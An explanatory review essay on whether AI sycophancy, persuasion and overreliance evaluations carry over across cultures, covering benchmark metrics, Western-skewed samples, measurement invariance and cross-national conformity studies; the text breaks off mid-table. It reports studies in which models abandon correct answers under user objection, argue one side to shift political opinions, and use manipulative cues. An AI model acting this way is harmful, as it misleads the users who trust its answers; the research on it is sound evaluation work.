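# Do sycophancy, persuasion and overreliance evaluations of AI generalise across cultures?

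## What the evaluations measure, and on whom

Sycophancy, persuasion and overreliance evaluations test how AI systems influence their users. The systems are mostly large language models, programs such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini that write replies to users' messages. A model may flatter a user, persuade the user of a belief, or give bad advice that the user then follows. AI companies, universities and government institutes test for these behaviours, and some results appear in public safety documents. Google DeepMind included findings on manipulation in the model card for Gemini 3 Pro, the technical summary published with the model's release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the methods behind those findings.

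People all over the world use these models, but the participants in the experiments mostly live in the United States or the United Kingdom and mostly chat in English. Whether this matters depends on whether people elsewhere respond the same way to the same chatbot, and whether the chatbot behaves the same way in other languages. Results from a single country can't settle either question.

### The basic metrics

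Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or validate a user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. In the simplest test, researchers ask a model a question with a known answer, object to its reply, and count how often it changes its answer. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) ran this test on ChatGPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with mathematics problems and medical questions. The models changed their answers in 58.19% of cases.

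That figure includes the 43.52% of cases in which the model ended up with the correct answer, as well as the 14.66% in which it ended up with a wrong one. A model that drops a mistake when somebody points it out is not obviously flattering anyone, so only the smaller number clearly counts as sycophancy on the definition above. Researchers dispute what counts as sycophancy, and cultures may also differ on it. Objections that cited a source produced the highest rate of changes for the worse, so the score depends partly on which kinds of objection the tester uses.

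Persuasion tests measure persuasive efficacy, which is how much contact with an AI system changes people's beliefs or actions compared with a control group. The largest example is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements, chatted with a model for two to ten turns, and rated the statements again. In the treatment group, the model had instructions to argue for one side. The effect is the average final opinion in that group minus the average in a control group that had no persuasive conversation. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the effect was 11.76 percentage points.

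Studies use a control group because opinions drift and people may answer differently the second time anyway, but the控 control conditions differ. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), control participants talked to an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that favoured one side, so their effect is what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The same model would probably show a smaller effect against this control than against a neutral one. Studies also measure different outcomes. One outcome in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) was signing a real UK petition, which counted only if people completed every step.

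Overreliance is acting on AI advice that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting advice that is right. In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) measured how often participants switched to the AI's answer when the AI was wrong and they had first disagreed with it. Doctors working through patient cases accepted 26% of the AI's misdiagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when their trust was lower.

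How this share is computed matters a good deal for comparing groups. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 reliance experiments and gives a formula that divides by all initial disagreements, including those where the AI was right. Suppose two groups take a quiz with two options per question, helped by an assistant that is right 70% of the time. Members of one group get 80% right on their own, members of the other 60%, their mistakes are unrelated to the assistant's, and everybody gives in to wrong advice a quarter of the time. On Srinivasan and Thomason's measure, both groups score 25%. On Raees and Papangelis's formula, the better-informed group scores about 16% and the worse-informed group about 10%, although the groups are equally susceptible to wrong advice and differ only in how well they know the material. People who went to school in different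 countries may well differ in how well they know school science, the material Srinivasan and Thomason used with lay participants.

### The model alone, and the model with a person

*SycEval* involved no human users. Testers can cheaply repeat this kind of test on every new model and in every language for which a translation exists. It measures the model's behaviour, but only an experiment with people can show whether that behaviour would mislead anyone.

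Akbulut and colleagues distinguish propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative cues, from efficacy, which is how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India, they found that propensity did not consistently predict efficacy. So even if a model produced as many manipulative cues in Hindi as in English, Hindi speakers might respond to them differently from English speakers.

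Some tests use a second model to play the user. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) simulated both sides of every conversation because talk of mental health or politics might have upset real volunteers. That is a reasonable concern, but it means the simulated users have whatever conversational habits the model attributes to people.

### Where culture enters

Culture can reach a score through the language of the prompt, through the people who take part, and through whoever rates the output.

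A model that keeps its answer when a user objects in English may change it when the user makes the same objection in another language, or the reverse. Testing only in English cannot detect either difference.

Participants in different countries may differ in how readily they agree, defer or doubt, but they also differ in their politics, so changing the country usually means changing the material. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports election experiments in the US, Canada and Poland. American participants chose a priority from a list that included gun policy and Supreme Court appointments, while the Polish list included Church–state relations, the rule of law and the EU. It makes sense to use topics that matter to each country's voters, but any difference between the two results could come from the topics as easily as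 from the people.

Rating is easier to overlook, but a person or model has to decide whether a reply counts as flattery or an argument as an appeal to fear. For the American election experiment, Lin and colleagues had two language models score every conversation for 27 persuasion strategies, a list they assembled from academic work, campaign practitioners and a third model's suggestions. *Spontaneous Persuasion* acknowledges that its categories may lean Western, because the psychology and linguistics behind them mostly concerned English communication in Western communities. That slant could enter even though the study had no human participants.

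Language, country and culture are different things, and evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others. Translating a prompt into Hindi tests the model in Hindi but provides no data on Indian users, many of whom would have typed in English. Similarly, a study of several countries may not cover several cultures. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (2026) covers seven countries, all Western and rich, and warns against generalising its results beyond the West.

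Researchers mostly use country as a stand-in for culture because they have little else to go on. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, did so in a review of user studies because the papers typically reported no clue to culture other than country or region. They note that nationality and culture do not always coincide, but cite an analysis in which groupings such as ethnicity explained very little beyond what nations already explained. Linxen, Sturm and colleagues (2021), in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, are more cautious because people within one country can differ greatly in class, education and income. Both points seem right, so country is a usable label for a sample but does not explain well why two samples differ.

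### What "generalise" can mean

When a persuasion experiment is repeated in another country, saying that the result "generalises" might mean any of three things. The level of the score might be the same, so that people end up, on average, at the same point on the opinion scale. The treatment effect, which is the difference in outcome between people randomly assigned to the AI condition and to the control condition, might be the same. Or only the ranking of models might be the same. Some invented numbers, on a scale of 0 to 100, show how one of these can stay the same while another changes.

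| | Control group | After model X | After model Y | Effect of X | Effect of Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 50 | 60 | 58 | 10 | 8 |
| Country B | 65 | 75 | 73 | 10 | 8 |
| Country C | 50 | 55 | 54 | 5 | 4 |
| Country D | 50 | 58 | 60 | 8 | 10 |

Every level differs between countries A and B, but both effects are identical. In C, the effects are half as large as in A, and X is still ahead of Y. Averaged over the two models, the effect of talking to an AI in D is 9 points, the same as in A, but Y is ahead of X. Pooling the models would therefore make D look like a perfect replication of A.

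If each model's effect is the same in two countries, the models must rank the same in both, but the ranking can be the same even if the effects differ in size. Levels are the least likely to carry over between countries because they include influences such as a national habit of answering near the top of the scale. Subtracting a control group's result removes any influence that shifts both groups equally.

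Rankings can also be fragile when models' scores are close. Among Hackenburg and colleagues' UK participants, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o outscored GPT-4.5 by 11.76 points to 10.51. That gap is statistically reliable in the UK, but a shift of 1.5 points towards GPT-4.5 in another country would reverse the ranking.

Which sense of "generalise" matters depends on how the results are used. A company choosing the less persuasive of two models needs only the ranking to hold across countries. A regulator capping the share of wrong advice that people follow needs the level to hold, which is the hardest result to generalise from one country to another.

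### Who takes part

The standard complaint about samples dates from 2010, when the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan labelled them WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). *WEIRD FAccTs* (Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues, 2023) restates the finding that 96% of research samples in psychology came from populations that make up 12% of humanity. Linxen and colleagues credit the 96% figure to a 2008 count by Jeffrey Arnett, who looked only at journals of the American Psychological Association.

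Henrich and his co-authors also argued that American participants are outliers on many psychological measures. This second claim matters more than the first, because narrow sampling would be harmless if people everywhere responded to a chatbot in the same way.

Several later audits examined participant samples in computing research. Linxen and colleagues reviewed five years of papers from CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction, and Septiandri and colleagues did the same for FAccT, a conference on the fairness, accountability and transparency of AI. Peters and Carman reviewed studies of how users respond to explanations of AI decisions, which overlap with work on overreliance. *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* (2023) covers experiments with robots.

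| Audit | Research covered | Western or WEIRD share |
|---|---|---|
| Linxen and colleagues | CHI, 2016–2020 | 73.1% of 1,507 participant samples |
| Septiandri and colleagues | FAccT, 2018–2022 | 84% of 128 papers had only Western participants |
| Peters and Carman | AI explanation studies, 2012–2022 | 81.3% of 107 papers had only WEIRD participants |
| *Not Only WEIRD but "Uncanny"?* | Human–robot interaction | 79.2% of 9,977 participants with a reported nationality |

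These percentages should not be used to rank the fields, because they count different things (samples, papers, people). All of them leave out studies that did not report where the participants lived. At CHI, the country was stated or could be inferred for only 38.9% of papers with human participants. Peters and Carman found no cultural information in 99 of their 206 papers. The field's true share of papers with all-WEIRD samples would be 42% if none of those 99 had one, and 90% if all of them did. It is probably closer to 90%, because Linxen and colleagues observed that authors rarely name the country when readers can assume it is the United States, and they call their own 73% figure conservative.

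Convenience explains a lot of this. In 81% of the CHI papers with a known country, participants came from the same country as at least one author's institution. Many papers also generalise beyond the people they sampled. Of the 107 papers Peters and Carman reviewed, 75 stated results about "users" or "people" in general, and 63 of those 75 had only WEIRD participants. The sweeping claims they quote include one about reliance, that humans often fail to trust an AI when they should and follow it when they should not.

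None of these audits counts AI persuasion experiments. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven experiments that compared AI with human persuaders. The 17,422 participants came mostly from the US and other English-speaking countries. Overall, AI and humans were equally persuasive, but the results varied far more between experiments than chance would explain. The researchers examined whether the choice of model, the conversation format and the topic accounted for this variation, but they could hardly have tested the effect of country with these samples.

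Newer persuasion studies draw on much the same populations. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited in the UK, and the experiments on expert persuaders and on petitions concerned British policies and petitions. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested whether a lesson in how language models work makes people harder to persuade, using data from 274 English-speaking US residents.

Reliance research is similar. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. Their participants were 199 US residents from the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, and about 86% of those who gave their education had a college degree or were studying for one. Srinivasan and Thomason recruited fluent English speakers from the UK and the US. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) required US residence and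 English as a first language, and 401 people completed the study. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used lay users or crowdworkers. Their summary table has columns for the type of participant, decision and explanation, but not for country.

The claim that most participants are Western and English-speaking holds up, with some qualifications. One is that some Western participants live outside the English-speaking world. Lin and colleagues had 2,118 participants in Poland, which the CHI and FAccT audits would class as Western because it belongs to the EU. Adding Poland to an American study therefore extends the sample beyond English-speaking countries but not beyond the West.

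There are exceptions. Akbulut and colleagues included India because earlier persuasion work had concentrated on the US and the UK, and they report significant differences between locations. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) supported its main results with additional experiments in the UK and Asia. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) comes from the University of Hong Kong, but its 53 participants were all proficient in both English and Chinese, so they are not typical of people who live their lives in Chinese.

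The trend is harder to read because the non-Western share of CHI samples rose unevenly. It went from 16% in 2016 to 29% in 2017, fell to 23% in 2018, and was 30% in both 2019 and 2020.

Peters and Carman excluded papers that were not in English, and Hölbling and colleagues restricted their search in the same way. Both counts would therefore miss a persuasion experiment that a team in China or Brazil published in its own language.

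## Measurement invariance: when scores from two groups can be compared

Recruiting participants outside the West would widen the samples, but it wouldn't guarantee comparable scores. Suppose people in two countries fill in a questionnaire about how much they rely on an AI assistant, and the averages on a seven-point scale are 4.0 and 4.5. People in the higher-scoring country may rely on AI more. Or they may be more willing to agree with any statement on a questionnaire, or the translator may have chosen a milder word for "rely". If the questionnaire had the property psychologists call measurement invariance, we could rule out the last two explanations.

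### The definition

Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, gave the definition that later authors quote, and credited it to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. Call a person's observed score x, their level of the trait behind it w, and their group v. The score is measurement invariant if

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

for every combination of x, w and v that can occur. F(x | w) stands for the distribution of scores among people whose trait level is w, so the equation requires that distribution to be the same in every group. If you already know how much somebody relies on AI, learning which country they live in shouldn't help you predict their questionnaire score. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply the same definition to language models that take human personality tests.

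The definition allows for real differences between groups. Brazilians could rely on AI far more than Danes and score far higher on a perfectly invariant questionnaire. Two countries could also have identical averages on a biased questionnaire if the bias hid a real gap.

Measurement invariance is stricter than many comparisons require, because it covers the whole distribution of scores, including their spread. Comparing averages requires only that people with the same level of the trait get the same expected score, whichever group they belong to.

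Invariance is always relative to a particular grouping. Meredith notes that a test may be invariant between men and women but not between groups defined by both sex and age. Similarly, a questionnaire could work equally well for Indians and Britons overall but still be biased between Indian cities and villages.

*Don't let MI be misunderstood* restates measurement invariance in causal terms, using diagrams with arrows between variables. On this reading, invariance fails when something about the country affects people's answers without going through the trait being measured.

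### Intercepts and loadings

Nobody can observe the trait directly, so researchers model it. In factor analysis, the usual approach, each questionnaire item gets its own equation. For a person in group g,

score = intercept(g) + loading(g) × trait + error.

The intercept is the expected score of a person at zero on the trait. The loading is how many points the score rises for each extra unit of the trait, and the error covers everything else that affects the answer. The intercept and the loading may both differ between countries, and each difference distorts comparisons in its own way.

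In three hypothetical countries, people rely on AI to the same degree. Average reliance, the trait being measured, is 2.0 in each country's control group, and a conversation with a persuasive assistant raises it to 2.5.

| | Intercept | Loading | Control group's score | Score after the AI | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 4.00 | 4.50 | 0.50 |
| Country B | 2.5 | 1.0 | 4.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 |
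| Country C | 2.0 | 0.7 | 3.40 | 3.75 | 0.35 |

People in B answer agreeably, which adds half a point to their scores. In a survey of the control groups, B would score half a point higher than A on reliance, even though the two rely equally. But in the experiment, subtracting the control group's average removes the extra half-point, so A and B show the same effect.

Country C has the same intercept as A, but each unit of reliance moves the score by only 0.7 points. This might happen if people there avoid the ends of the scale, or if the translated item is vaguer. The true shift of 0.5 shows up as 0.35, and a control group can't correct this because the loading multiplies the shift itself. Someone comparing A with C would conclude that the assistant is 30% less effective in C. C's control average is 0.6 points lower than A's, so unequal loadings also distort levels.

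Comparing treatment effects therefore requires equal loadings, and comparing levels also requires equal intercepts. *Measurement Invariance* (Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015) makes the same distinction for survey research, where comparing averages requires a stricter form of invariance than comparing regression coefficients. A treatment effect is the regression coefficient on assignment to the AI condition.

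Rankings of AI models can hold even when loadings are unequal. Multiplying two effects by the same positive number doesn't change which is larger, so if model X moves scores in C more than model Y does, it also moves the trait more in C. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) found something loosely similar when testing models' own cultural values. The models kept the same order across languages and other changes of set-up, even when scores shifted by more than 20% of the scale.

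The cancellation in country B depends on agreeable answering adding the same half-point in both arms of the experiment. It may add more in the treatment group, where participants have just spent ten minutes with a courteous chatbot and may feel obliged to be nice about it. If it adds 0.8 there and 0.5 among the controls, the measured effect becomes 0.80 instead of 0.50. Experiences do sometimes change how people use a scale. Van De Schoot and colleagues describe a study of soldiers whose posttraumatic stress scores before and after traumatic events in Afghanistan or Iraq were virtually impossible to compare, because the thresholds for giving a particular answer had moved.

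Researchers often report effects in standard deviations, but this only partly corrects for unequal units. If the trait and the error each have a variance of 1, scores have a standard deviation of √(1.0² + 1), or about 1.41, in A and √(0.7² + 1), or about 1.22, in C. The standardised effects are then 0.35 in A and 0.29 in C, even though the true shift is the same.

### Four levels of invariance

Psychometricians distinguish four levels of invariance, and each keeps the conditions of the level before it.

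| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to the trait | The structure of the trait, but no numbers |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Treatment effects, covariances, regression slopes |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Averages |
| Strict | Error variances as well | The spread of scores, and people's chances of passing a cut-off |

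Configural invariance can fail on a single item. Asking a relative to check the AI's answer might signal distrust of AI in one country, while in another people do it with any important decision. The item would then measure reliance in the first country and family life in the second, and a total score that included it would mean different things in each.

Metric invariance alone is like having one weather station that records temperature in Celsius and another that uses kelvins. A degree Celsius is the same size as a kelvin, but the two scales have different zeros. Without converting the readings, we can compare how much the day warmed up at each station, but not how warm it was. Scalar invariance adds the common zero needed to compare the temperatures themselves.

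Strict invariance matters when somebody sets a threshold, but evaluators who only compare averages don't need it. Suppose a regulator counts users as dangerously reliant if they score above 5, and scores in two countries are normally distributed with an average of 4. If the standard deviation is 1.0 in the first country and 1.3 in the second, only because answers there are noisier, 16% of users exceed the threshold in the first and 22% in the second. Meredith was concerned with hiring and university admissions, where noisier scores in one group give equally qualified people different chances of being selected.

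### How researchers test it

The standard method is multi-group factor analysis. Researchers first fit the factor model to all countries at once, letting each country have its own loadings and intercepts. If that model fits reasonably well, they force the loadings to be equal across countries, and then the intercepts. They accept each constraint if it makes the fit only slightly worse.

Researchers need a rule for how much the constraints can worsen the model's fit before they reject invariance. Traditionally they use a chi-square test, but in samples as large as those of cross-national surveys, it rejects invariance over even trivial differences. Cheung and Rensvold (2002) simulated two groups and recorded how 20 indices of fit changed when they added the constraints. One of the three indices they recommended was the comparative fit index (CFI), which equals 1 for a perfect fit. Researchers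 now widely treat a fall in CFI of more than 0.01 as a failure of invariance.

*Measurement Invariance of Liberal and Authoritarian Notions of Democracy* (Sokolov, 2021) describes Chen's 2007 guidelines as the most popular. Chen also uses a fall of 0.01 in the CFI, but requires a rise of more than 0.015 in a second index, the RMSEA, on which lower values are better. For loadings, Chen adds a third index.

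These rules can give different results for the same data. In *Facing off with Scylla and Charybdis*, van de Schoot, Kluytmans and colleagues (2013) analysed four-item ratings of willingness to implement an unpopular payment reform from 570 psychologists and 504 psychiatrists in the Netherlands. Constraining the loadings to be equal lowered the CFI from 0.992 to 0.990, and constraining the intercepts as well lowered it to 0.980. Equal loadings passed the chi-square test (p = 0.17) but equal intercepts failed it (p = 0.003), which would rule out comparing the two professions' averages. Equal intercepts pass under Chen's guidelines, because the fall of 0.010 in the CFI is within the limit and the RMSEA rose by only 0.008.

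Both sets of cut-offs also come from simulations with two groups. Sokolov reports a looser rule for large surveys, from Rutkowski and Svetina, which allows the CFI to fall by 0.02 and the RMSEA to rise by 0.03 when researchers test the loadings. So a scale can pass or fail depending on which paper's cut-offs the researcher uses, and a statement that it "showed metric invariance" is not very informative without the numbers.

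Educational testers more often ask about one item at a time. They speak of differential item functioning when people in one group find an item easier, or endorse it more often, than people in another group at the same level of the trait. Their usual tool is item response theory, which models the probability of a correct answer or a "yes" as

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(η − b))).

Here η is the person's level of the trait, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the probability rises as the trait increases. Discrimination corresponds to the loading in factor analysis, and difficulty roughly corresponds to the intercept.

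A questionnaire might include the item "I would let an AI assistant fill in my tax return". Fewer people will say yes in a country where the tax office already does this for most of them, even if they rely on AI just as much for other things. If a = 1 in both countries, but b = 0 in a country without this service and b = 1 in a country with it, people at η = 0 endorse the item 50% of the time in the first and 27% in the second. A total score containing several such items would understate how much people in the second country rely on AI.

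The two methods use different equations to test whether scores from different groups are comparable. Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993), in *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, applied both to mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

### Where the bias comes from

A failed invariance test shows that something differs between the groups, but gives little indication of what. Cross-cultural psychologists sort the possible causes with a scheme that goes back to van de Vijver and Leung. Van de Vijver's *Towards a Theory of Bias and Equivalence* distinguishes bias in the trait itself (construct bias), in the instrument as a whole (method bias) and in particular items (item bias).

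The example of the relative who checks the AI's answers shows construct bias on a small scale, because the behaviours that make up "reliance" differ between the two countries. If most items were like this, the researcher would have no common trait to measure and would need a different questionnaire.

Method bias comes from how people take the test. For example, one country's participants may be experienced crowdworkers on laptops, while another's are people new to studies, on phones. Differences in interview mode, response rates and sampling can also cause method bias. So can response styles, which are habits of answering scales, such as agreeing regardless of the question.

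Item bias often comes from translation, and *Translating Tests* gives incorrect word choice as an example. But an item can be biased even when it is translated perfectly. Meredith argued that items probably look biased because they also measure another characteristic that differs between the groups and that the test's designers weren't interested in. The tax item, for example, measures both reliance on AI and experience of doing one's own taxes.

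Item bias is the easiest of these to detect, because the biased item doesn't fit the pattern of the others. Method bias can be impossible to detect from the scores. Suppose agreeable answering adds 0.5 to every item in country B, and every item has a loading of 1. The data would be identical if nobody in B answered agreeably but people there averaged 0.5 higher on the trait, so no factor analysis can distinguish the two cases. By convention, the analysis treats any shift shared by all items as a difference in the trait, so the scores would pass a test of scalar invariance despite the false gap between A and B.

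In the Dutch data, the four intercepts were higher for psychologists than for psychiatrists by 0.193, 0.235, 0.167 and 0.324. The average, 0.23, equals the whole raw gap between the professions (2.46 against 2.23). The chi-square test picked up only the unevenness of these differences. If all four had been exactly 0.23, the intercepts would have passed the test, whether the psychologists were more willing or just more agreeable.

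Passing a test of scalar invariance is therefore weaker evidence that scores are comparable than people tend to assume. Questionnaire design can partly make up for this. If half the items read like "I follow its advice" and half like "I ignore its advice", a habit of agreeing raises the reliance score on the first half and lowers it on the second, which does make the intercepts uneven. Some surveys also add anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of fictional people that all respondents rate.

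Many behavioural outcomes can't be tested in these ways because they have only one indicator. Whether somebody signs a petition after talking to a chatbot, for example, is a single yes-or-no outcome, with no second item to check it against. This doesn't make signatures worse than questionnaires, and they avoid response styles altogether. But researchers have to justify comparing signature rates between countries using knowledge of those countries, such as how common petitions are and what people think happens to their names.

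### What to do when invariance fails

Full scalar invariance often fails, particularly in surveys of many countries. Researchers then have three main options short of giving up on the comparison.

With partial invariance, researchers keep the loadings and intercepts equal across countries for the items that work similarly in each, and let the others vary. The comparison then relies on the items held equal. Researchers disagree about how many of these are enough. van de Schoot and colleagues cite a rule of at least two items, and Sokolov cites a rule of at least half, so a five-item scale with two such items meets the first rule but not the second. The approach suits a scale with one or two badly biased items, but becomes laborious with many countries. Muthén and Asparouhov (2014) note in *IRT studies of many groups* that 50 countries require 1,225 pairwise comparisons for every item.

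Muthén and Asparouhov advocate a method called alignment, which they developed for this situation. It starts from the model in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. Many combinations of national averages and variances fit the data equally well, because lower intercepts can always offset a higher average. The software searches for the combination that minimises the total disagreement between countries' loadings and intercepts, with a penalty that favours a few large disagreements over many medium-sized ones. National averages can then be compared even though some items' loadings or intercepts still differ between countries.

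They tried alignment on a test of civic knowledge taken by about 40,000 fourteen-year-olds in 14 countries and two survey years. A standard statistical test clearly rejected scalar invariance. After alignment, 33% of the item thresholds (the equivalent of intercepts for right-or-wrong questions) and 11% of the loadings still differed significantly across groups, an average of 22%. Muthén and Asparouhov's rough rule is that the results are trustworthy up to 25%, and a simulation based on these estimates supported comparing the groups' averages.

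A known weakness of alignment is that, if most items share the same amount of bias, it treats them as the standard and flags the sound minority as deviating from it. Agreeable answering could easily produce that pattern on a questionnaire in which most items have the same direction, so alignment doesn't protect against the invisible kind of method bias either.

The remaining option is approximate Bayesian invariance. The ordinary test requires the differences between countries' loadings and intercepts to be exactly zero. The Bayesian version only assumes beforehand that they are probably close to zero, and the researcher sets how close by choosing a variance. A variance of 0.01 means about 95% of the differences should lie within 0.2 of zero. The method works best when many small differences cancel each other out, but a few large ones can still bias the averages.

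Early work suggested that even a variance of 0.05, which allows differences of up to about 0.44, did no harm. Sokolov reports later simulations suggesting that ranking countries correctly may require a variance between 0.005 and 0.01. A tolerance of 0.44 would admit loadings of 1.0 in one country and 0.7 in another, a difference that was enough to shrink the effect in country C by 30%. Researchers comparing treatment effects should therefore prefer the smaller variance, at least for loadings.

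Researchers sometimes combine these remedies. *Measurement invariance of the moral vitalism scale across 28 cultural groups* tested a five-item measure of the belief that good and evil are real forces in the world. Approximate scalar invariance failed at first. After the researchers loosened the intercepts of three of the five items, the model fitted well enough for them to conclude that averages were comparable across all 28 groups. That conclusion may be right, but the eventual fit isn't very strong evidence for it, because the researchers had so much freedom to loosen the model.

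### Is non-invariance an overstated problem?

Some social scientists think measurement invariance testing has gone too far. Their argument developed around the index of emancipative values, which Christian Welzel built from twelve questions in the World Values Survey. The questions cover personal autonomy, equality between the sexes, people's voice in public affairs, and how acceptable respondents find divorce, abortion and homosexuality. Many political science studies use the index to explain differences between countries, including how democratic they are.

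Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, tested whether Welzel's index measures the same thing across Welzel's own ten cultural zones. The index failed at the lowest level of measurement invariance. According to the article's supplement, every zone had at least one item with a loading below 0.30, a common minimum. Sokolov couldn't get the model to run in some zones without dropping items, and had to drop the question about protecting freedom of speech in five of the ten.

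Only the choice items had high loadings everywhere, so Sokolov tested those further. The CFI started at 1.000, as it always does for a one-factor model with three items. It fell to 0.911 with equal loadings and to 0.557 with equal intercepts, and both drops exceed the usual limit of 0.01 per step. In the Bayesian test, however, the choice items were approximately invariant across the zones with a variance of 0.01, and Sokolov concluded that researchers can validly compare this part of the index between countries.

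That conclusion is a bit shakier than it sounds, because it depends on which item the analysis uses as a reference point. When Sokolov used the homosexuality item instead of the divorce item, the model no longer fitted. It fitted with all three reference items only at a variance of 0.05, a tolerance that later simulations showed to be too generous for ranking groups. The evidence that the full index fails seems much stronger than the evidence that the choice items can be compared across groups.

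In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) argue that such failures are inconclusive and inconsequential. They are inconclusive because response scales have ends. On a scale from 1 to 10, answers in a country with an average of 5.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 4.5. In a country with an average of 9.5, the maximum is about 2.1, since nearly everybody must be near the top. Items that hardly vary can't vary together much either, so the loadings would change in any culture with such an average, even if everybody understood the questions in the same way.

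They call the failures inconsequential because the index still relates to other variables across countries as their theory predicts. Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, had already argued that such external relationships should be the main criterion of validity, ahead of how strongly the items correlate with one another.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues dispute both claims in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* (2022). On the arithmetic, they point to factor models for ordered categories, which treat the answer boxes as ranges on an underlying continuous scale. Answers can therefore bunch in the top box without automatically weakening the estimated link between items. Sokolov used an estimator of this kind, and the index still failed. Sokolov concedes that conventional factor analysis is unsuited to the autonomy and voice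 items, which ask people to rank priorities, but the equality items, which are ordinary agree-or-disagree statements, also failed.

Meuleman and colleagues reply to the argument from external links that a correlation between national averages is informative only if the averages are comparable, which is what is in dispute. A simulation in the supplement to Sokolov's article shows that if a national habit of answering raises scores on two different attitude scales in the same countries, the national averages correlate more strongly, and the extra correlation can be mistaken for support for the theory. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make the same objection in their title, *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*.

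In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) stood by the original position and offered a mathematical proof that non-invariance is an artefact of differing averages on closed scales.

Welzel and colleagues seem right that a failed test doesn't show that people in different cultures understood the questions differently. But their second claim doesn't follow from this, at least for experiments. If people in one country are already near the top of the scale before they talk to an AI, its effect on them will look small. This error is the same size whether arithmetic or culture caused it, and it is a good reason not to compare that effect with one measured in another country.

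Researchers also disagree about how a measure's items relate to what it measures. In a reflective measure, the trait causes the answers, so the items should correlate. In a formative measure, the items define the index, as income and education might define social status, so they needn't correlate. Welzel and colleagues regard value measures as formative. Meuleman and colleagues find the case for this too weak, as did Sokolov in 2018. But in 2021 Sokolov defended another of Welzel's measures on the grounds that it was formative. That measure, which had failed even configural invariance, recorded whether people in 60 countries considered things like military rule or theocracy essential features of democracy.

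A model that abandons correct answers under pressure does not necessarily praise users excessively, so a sycophancy benchmark that adds together scores for the two behaviours may well be formative. If it is, low correlations between its parts would not count against it, but its designers would still have to explain why the same parts, with the same weights, make up sycophancy in every culture.

The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Sokolov lists Meuleman and Daniel Oberski, who both signed the reply to Welzel, among those who had earlier argued that non-invariance often leaves the substantive conclusions intact. Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023), in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*, go further and argue that valid group comparisons do not require invariance.

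A sensible compromise is to check how much the failure affects the comparison being made. *Evaluating Sensitivity of Parameters of Interest* proposes the EPC-interest, a statistic that estimates how much a chosen result would change if the researcher dropped a particular equality constraint. Suppose a persuasion experiment finds that treatment effects in two countries differ by 2 points when the loadings are held equal. If the difference becomes 1.9 when each country has its own loading, the failed test hardly matters, but if it drops to zero, the experiment has found no evidence that people in the two countries respond differently.

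## Psychology experiments on conformity, obedience and compliance across countries

In 1961, the psychologist Stanley Milgram reported that Norwegian students went along with a group more often than French students did. Psychologists have run similar comparisons ever since, testing the influence of other people rather than AI. If nationality made little difference to how people respond to each other, we would have some reason to expect the results of AI evaluations to generalise across cultures.

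Many of these experiments also avoid the problems with questionnaires because they measure what participants do, such as naming the wrong line or pressing a switch.

### Conformity

Solomon Asch's line task dates from the early 1950s. A participant and several other people look at a line and say which of three other lines is the same length. People working alone almost never get it wrong. But the other people are secretly working with the experimenter, and on 12 of the 18 trials they all give the same wrong answer. In Asch's main experiments, participants agreed with them on 37% of those trials.

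Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, pooled 133 experiments that used this task, with 4,627 participants in 17 countries. They measured conformity as the gap in errors between participants under pressure and a control group, divided by the standard deviation among the participants under pressure. The average was 0.92 standard deviations. Participants gave the group's wrong answer 29% of the time on average, and the rate ranged from 0% to 60%.

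To explain the variation, Bond and Smith used a dimension called individualism–collectivism. In an individualist culture, people may put their own goals ahead of those of their family, employer or country, while in a collectivist culture the group's goals should come first. Bond and Smith took national scores from three international surveys, including Geert Hofstede's survey of IBM employees. By all three sets of scores, participants conformed more in collectivist countries.

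The table gives the sizes implied by their analysis with Hofstede's scores, which run roughly from 0 to 100. Each row holds the experiments' other measured features constant.

| Difference between two experiments | Expected difference in conformity, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Country scores 50 points higher on individualism | −0.35 |
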